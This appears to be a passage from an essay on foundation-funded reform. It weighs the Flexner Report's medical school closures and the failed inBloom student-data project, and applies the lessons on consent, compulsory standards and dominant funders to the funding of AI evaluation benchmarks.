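The closures may also have saved lives. *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era* (Clay, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared American counties between 1900 and 1930 by their exposure to closures, based on how far they were from the closing schools, how many doctors those schools had produced, and when they closed. Closures within 300 miles reduced the number of doctors per head by 4%. Infant mortality fell by 8% and other mortality by 4%, which suggests that some badly trained doctors had been doing more harm than good.

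The size of the benefit is uncertain. The team's earlier slides, *Medical School Closures and Health Care Market Adjustment in the Flexner Report Era* (2023), used a 200-mile limit and put the fall in infant mortality at 4.2%. County-wide averages also can't show whether Black families shared in the gain. Rural patients may have lost out too. National History Day's *The Consequences of Reform* quotes research by Carolyn Moehling and colleagues, who found that costlier training kept out poor and rural students, so fewer new doctors went to the countryside.

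Historians disagree about how much of this Flexner caused. *The Xavier Ochsner College of Medicine* calls him "the most influential factor" in the Black schools' demise. But Campbell and colleagues note that enrolment at those schools began to fall in 1906, when medical schools started to require a four-year high school diploma, which few Black students in the segregated South could get. Enrolment records up to 1930 suggest that the AMA, the licensing boards and the shortage of preparatory education together mattered more than the report.

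The same caution applies to the lives saved, because Clay and colleagues studied a wave of closures that began around 1905. Flexner's report joined a campaign already under way, so it deserves only part of the credit and part of the blame. Its particular contribution was to give the AMA's programme the support of a body that did not compete with the schools it judged.

### Who elected the foundations?

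Critics objected to foundations on democratic grounds before they could cite inBloom or the Flexner closures as examples. When Rockefeller sought a congressional charter for his foundation in 1912, the minister John Haynes Holmes told the Senate that it was "repugnant to the whole idea of a democratic society" (Big Education Ape, 2017). Congress refused, and Rockefeller got his charter from New York State.

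Rob Reich, a Stanford scholar of philanthropy, accepts much of the charge. His *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?* describes foundations as amplifying the voices of the rich. They answer to hardly anyone, can follow a donor's wishes forever, and receive generous tax breaks, so the public helps pay for choices it does not make. "Foundations are plutocratic," he concedes in a passage quoted in Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*. "We should not pretend otherwise."

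Rob Reich nevertheless gives two reasons for keeping foundations, which Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013) reproduces. His pluralism argument is that foundations can pay for public goods that a government would not choose. His discovery argument is that they can take risks over a longer period than a company with customers or a politician facing an election. On this view, a foundation runs the experiment and the public then decides whether to adopt the result.

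inBloom partly fits this defence, because the public did decide. Voters in Colorado and legislators in New York rejected the project within 14 months of its launch, and the Gates Foundation could not overrule them. But inBloom was a poor experiment. It had one year of initial funding and a national launch, with no trial small enough to fail quietly. It closed before anyone could learn whether combining pupils' records helped them to learn. And by tying federal money to participation, New York made it expensive for a district to say no.

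The Flexner reforms fit Reich's account only formally. State boards adopted standards that a foundation had promoted, but most Black Southerners could not vote in 1910, so the people who lost the most schools had almost no say in the decision. The states could also have compared patients' survival under doctors from different schools before making the criteria compulsory, but nobody ran such a trial, and the best estimates of the effect on mortality came more than a century later. By then the closures were hard to reverse, because repealing the criteria would not have reopened the schools.

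Some critics doubt that large foundations still behave as Reich hopes. Diane Ravitch, a historian of education who became one of inBloom's best-known opponents, agrees in *Funding Conventional Wisdom* (2013) that education foundations once tried diverse ideas and ran pilot projects, but argues that this changed around the start of the century. Philanthropy Daily questions Reich's assumption that a foundation needs to be big enough to counterbalance the state, and cites the Gates Foundation's dominance of education as an example of what size can lead to.

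Reich's defence is strongest when a foundation tries something small, measures the result and leaves people free to refuse it. The Council on Library Resources came close to this when it paid for 16 libraries to test MARC before the format was fixed, but inBloom and the Flexner reforms did not.

### Consent from the people affected

inBloom's supporters counted states and pupils, but the pupils' families had not agreed to anything. The equivalent warning sign in AI evaluation is a list of backers that includes everyone who will use a test and nobody whom it concerns. Suppose a donor funds a benchmark for hospital AI that uses real patients' records. Ten hospitals might sign up while their patients learn about it from a newspaper. The hospitals' lawyers could be right that the law permits it, and the patients could still get the project stopped.

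The remedy is to ask people early, while the design can still change, and to let them refuse. This is harder than consulting experts. Even Aspen Digital's careful plan for benchmarks on hunger used opinion polls to choose the subject and specialists to define a good answer.

### A narrow test made compulsory

Flexner's criteria did the most damage once schools had to meet them to operate. A donor should therefore worry when a government or a large buyer proposes to require a test before anyone has shown that systems that pass it cause less harm. A donor should also worry when requirements measure resources. If a rule for accrediting AI evaluators demanded 20 full-time staff and a secure computing facility, METR could probably meet it, but a four-person group that checks medical chatbots in Hausa could not, even if its work was excellent.

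Before backing such a rule, a donor could find out which evaluators would fail it, whom they serve and how much it would cost to bring them up to standard. The General Education Board eventually did something like this for Meharry, which received about $8 million over 30 years. But the grants began in 1916, after three of the five condemned Black schools had closed.

### One dominant funder

The Gates Foundation supplied most of inBloom's money. Medical education had two sets of donors, Carnegie and Rockefeller, but Flexner wrote the criteria for one and then directed grants for the other, so a school that disagreed with him had few other places to seek funding. AI evaluation also depends heavily on a small number of donors. It would be a bad sign if the people who draft a standard also decide which evaluators get grants, or if researchers who think the standard is wrong cannot find anyone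 to fund a rival. A large donor can reduce this risk by limiting its share of the budget and paying for at least one serious attempt to prove the standard wrong.

A project with a dominant funder also attracts opposition from that funder's opponents. Bates recalls an opponent of inBloom showing a slide of Bill Gates with devil's horns, and much of the campaign against inBloom was about the motives of Gates and News Corp. If Anthropic shareholders paid for most of a safety test, people who distrust Anthropic would have the same reason to dismiss the test, even if every result were correct.
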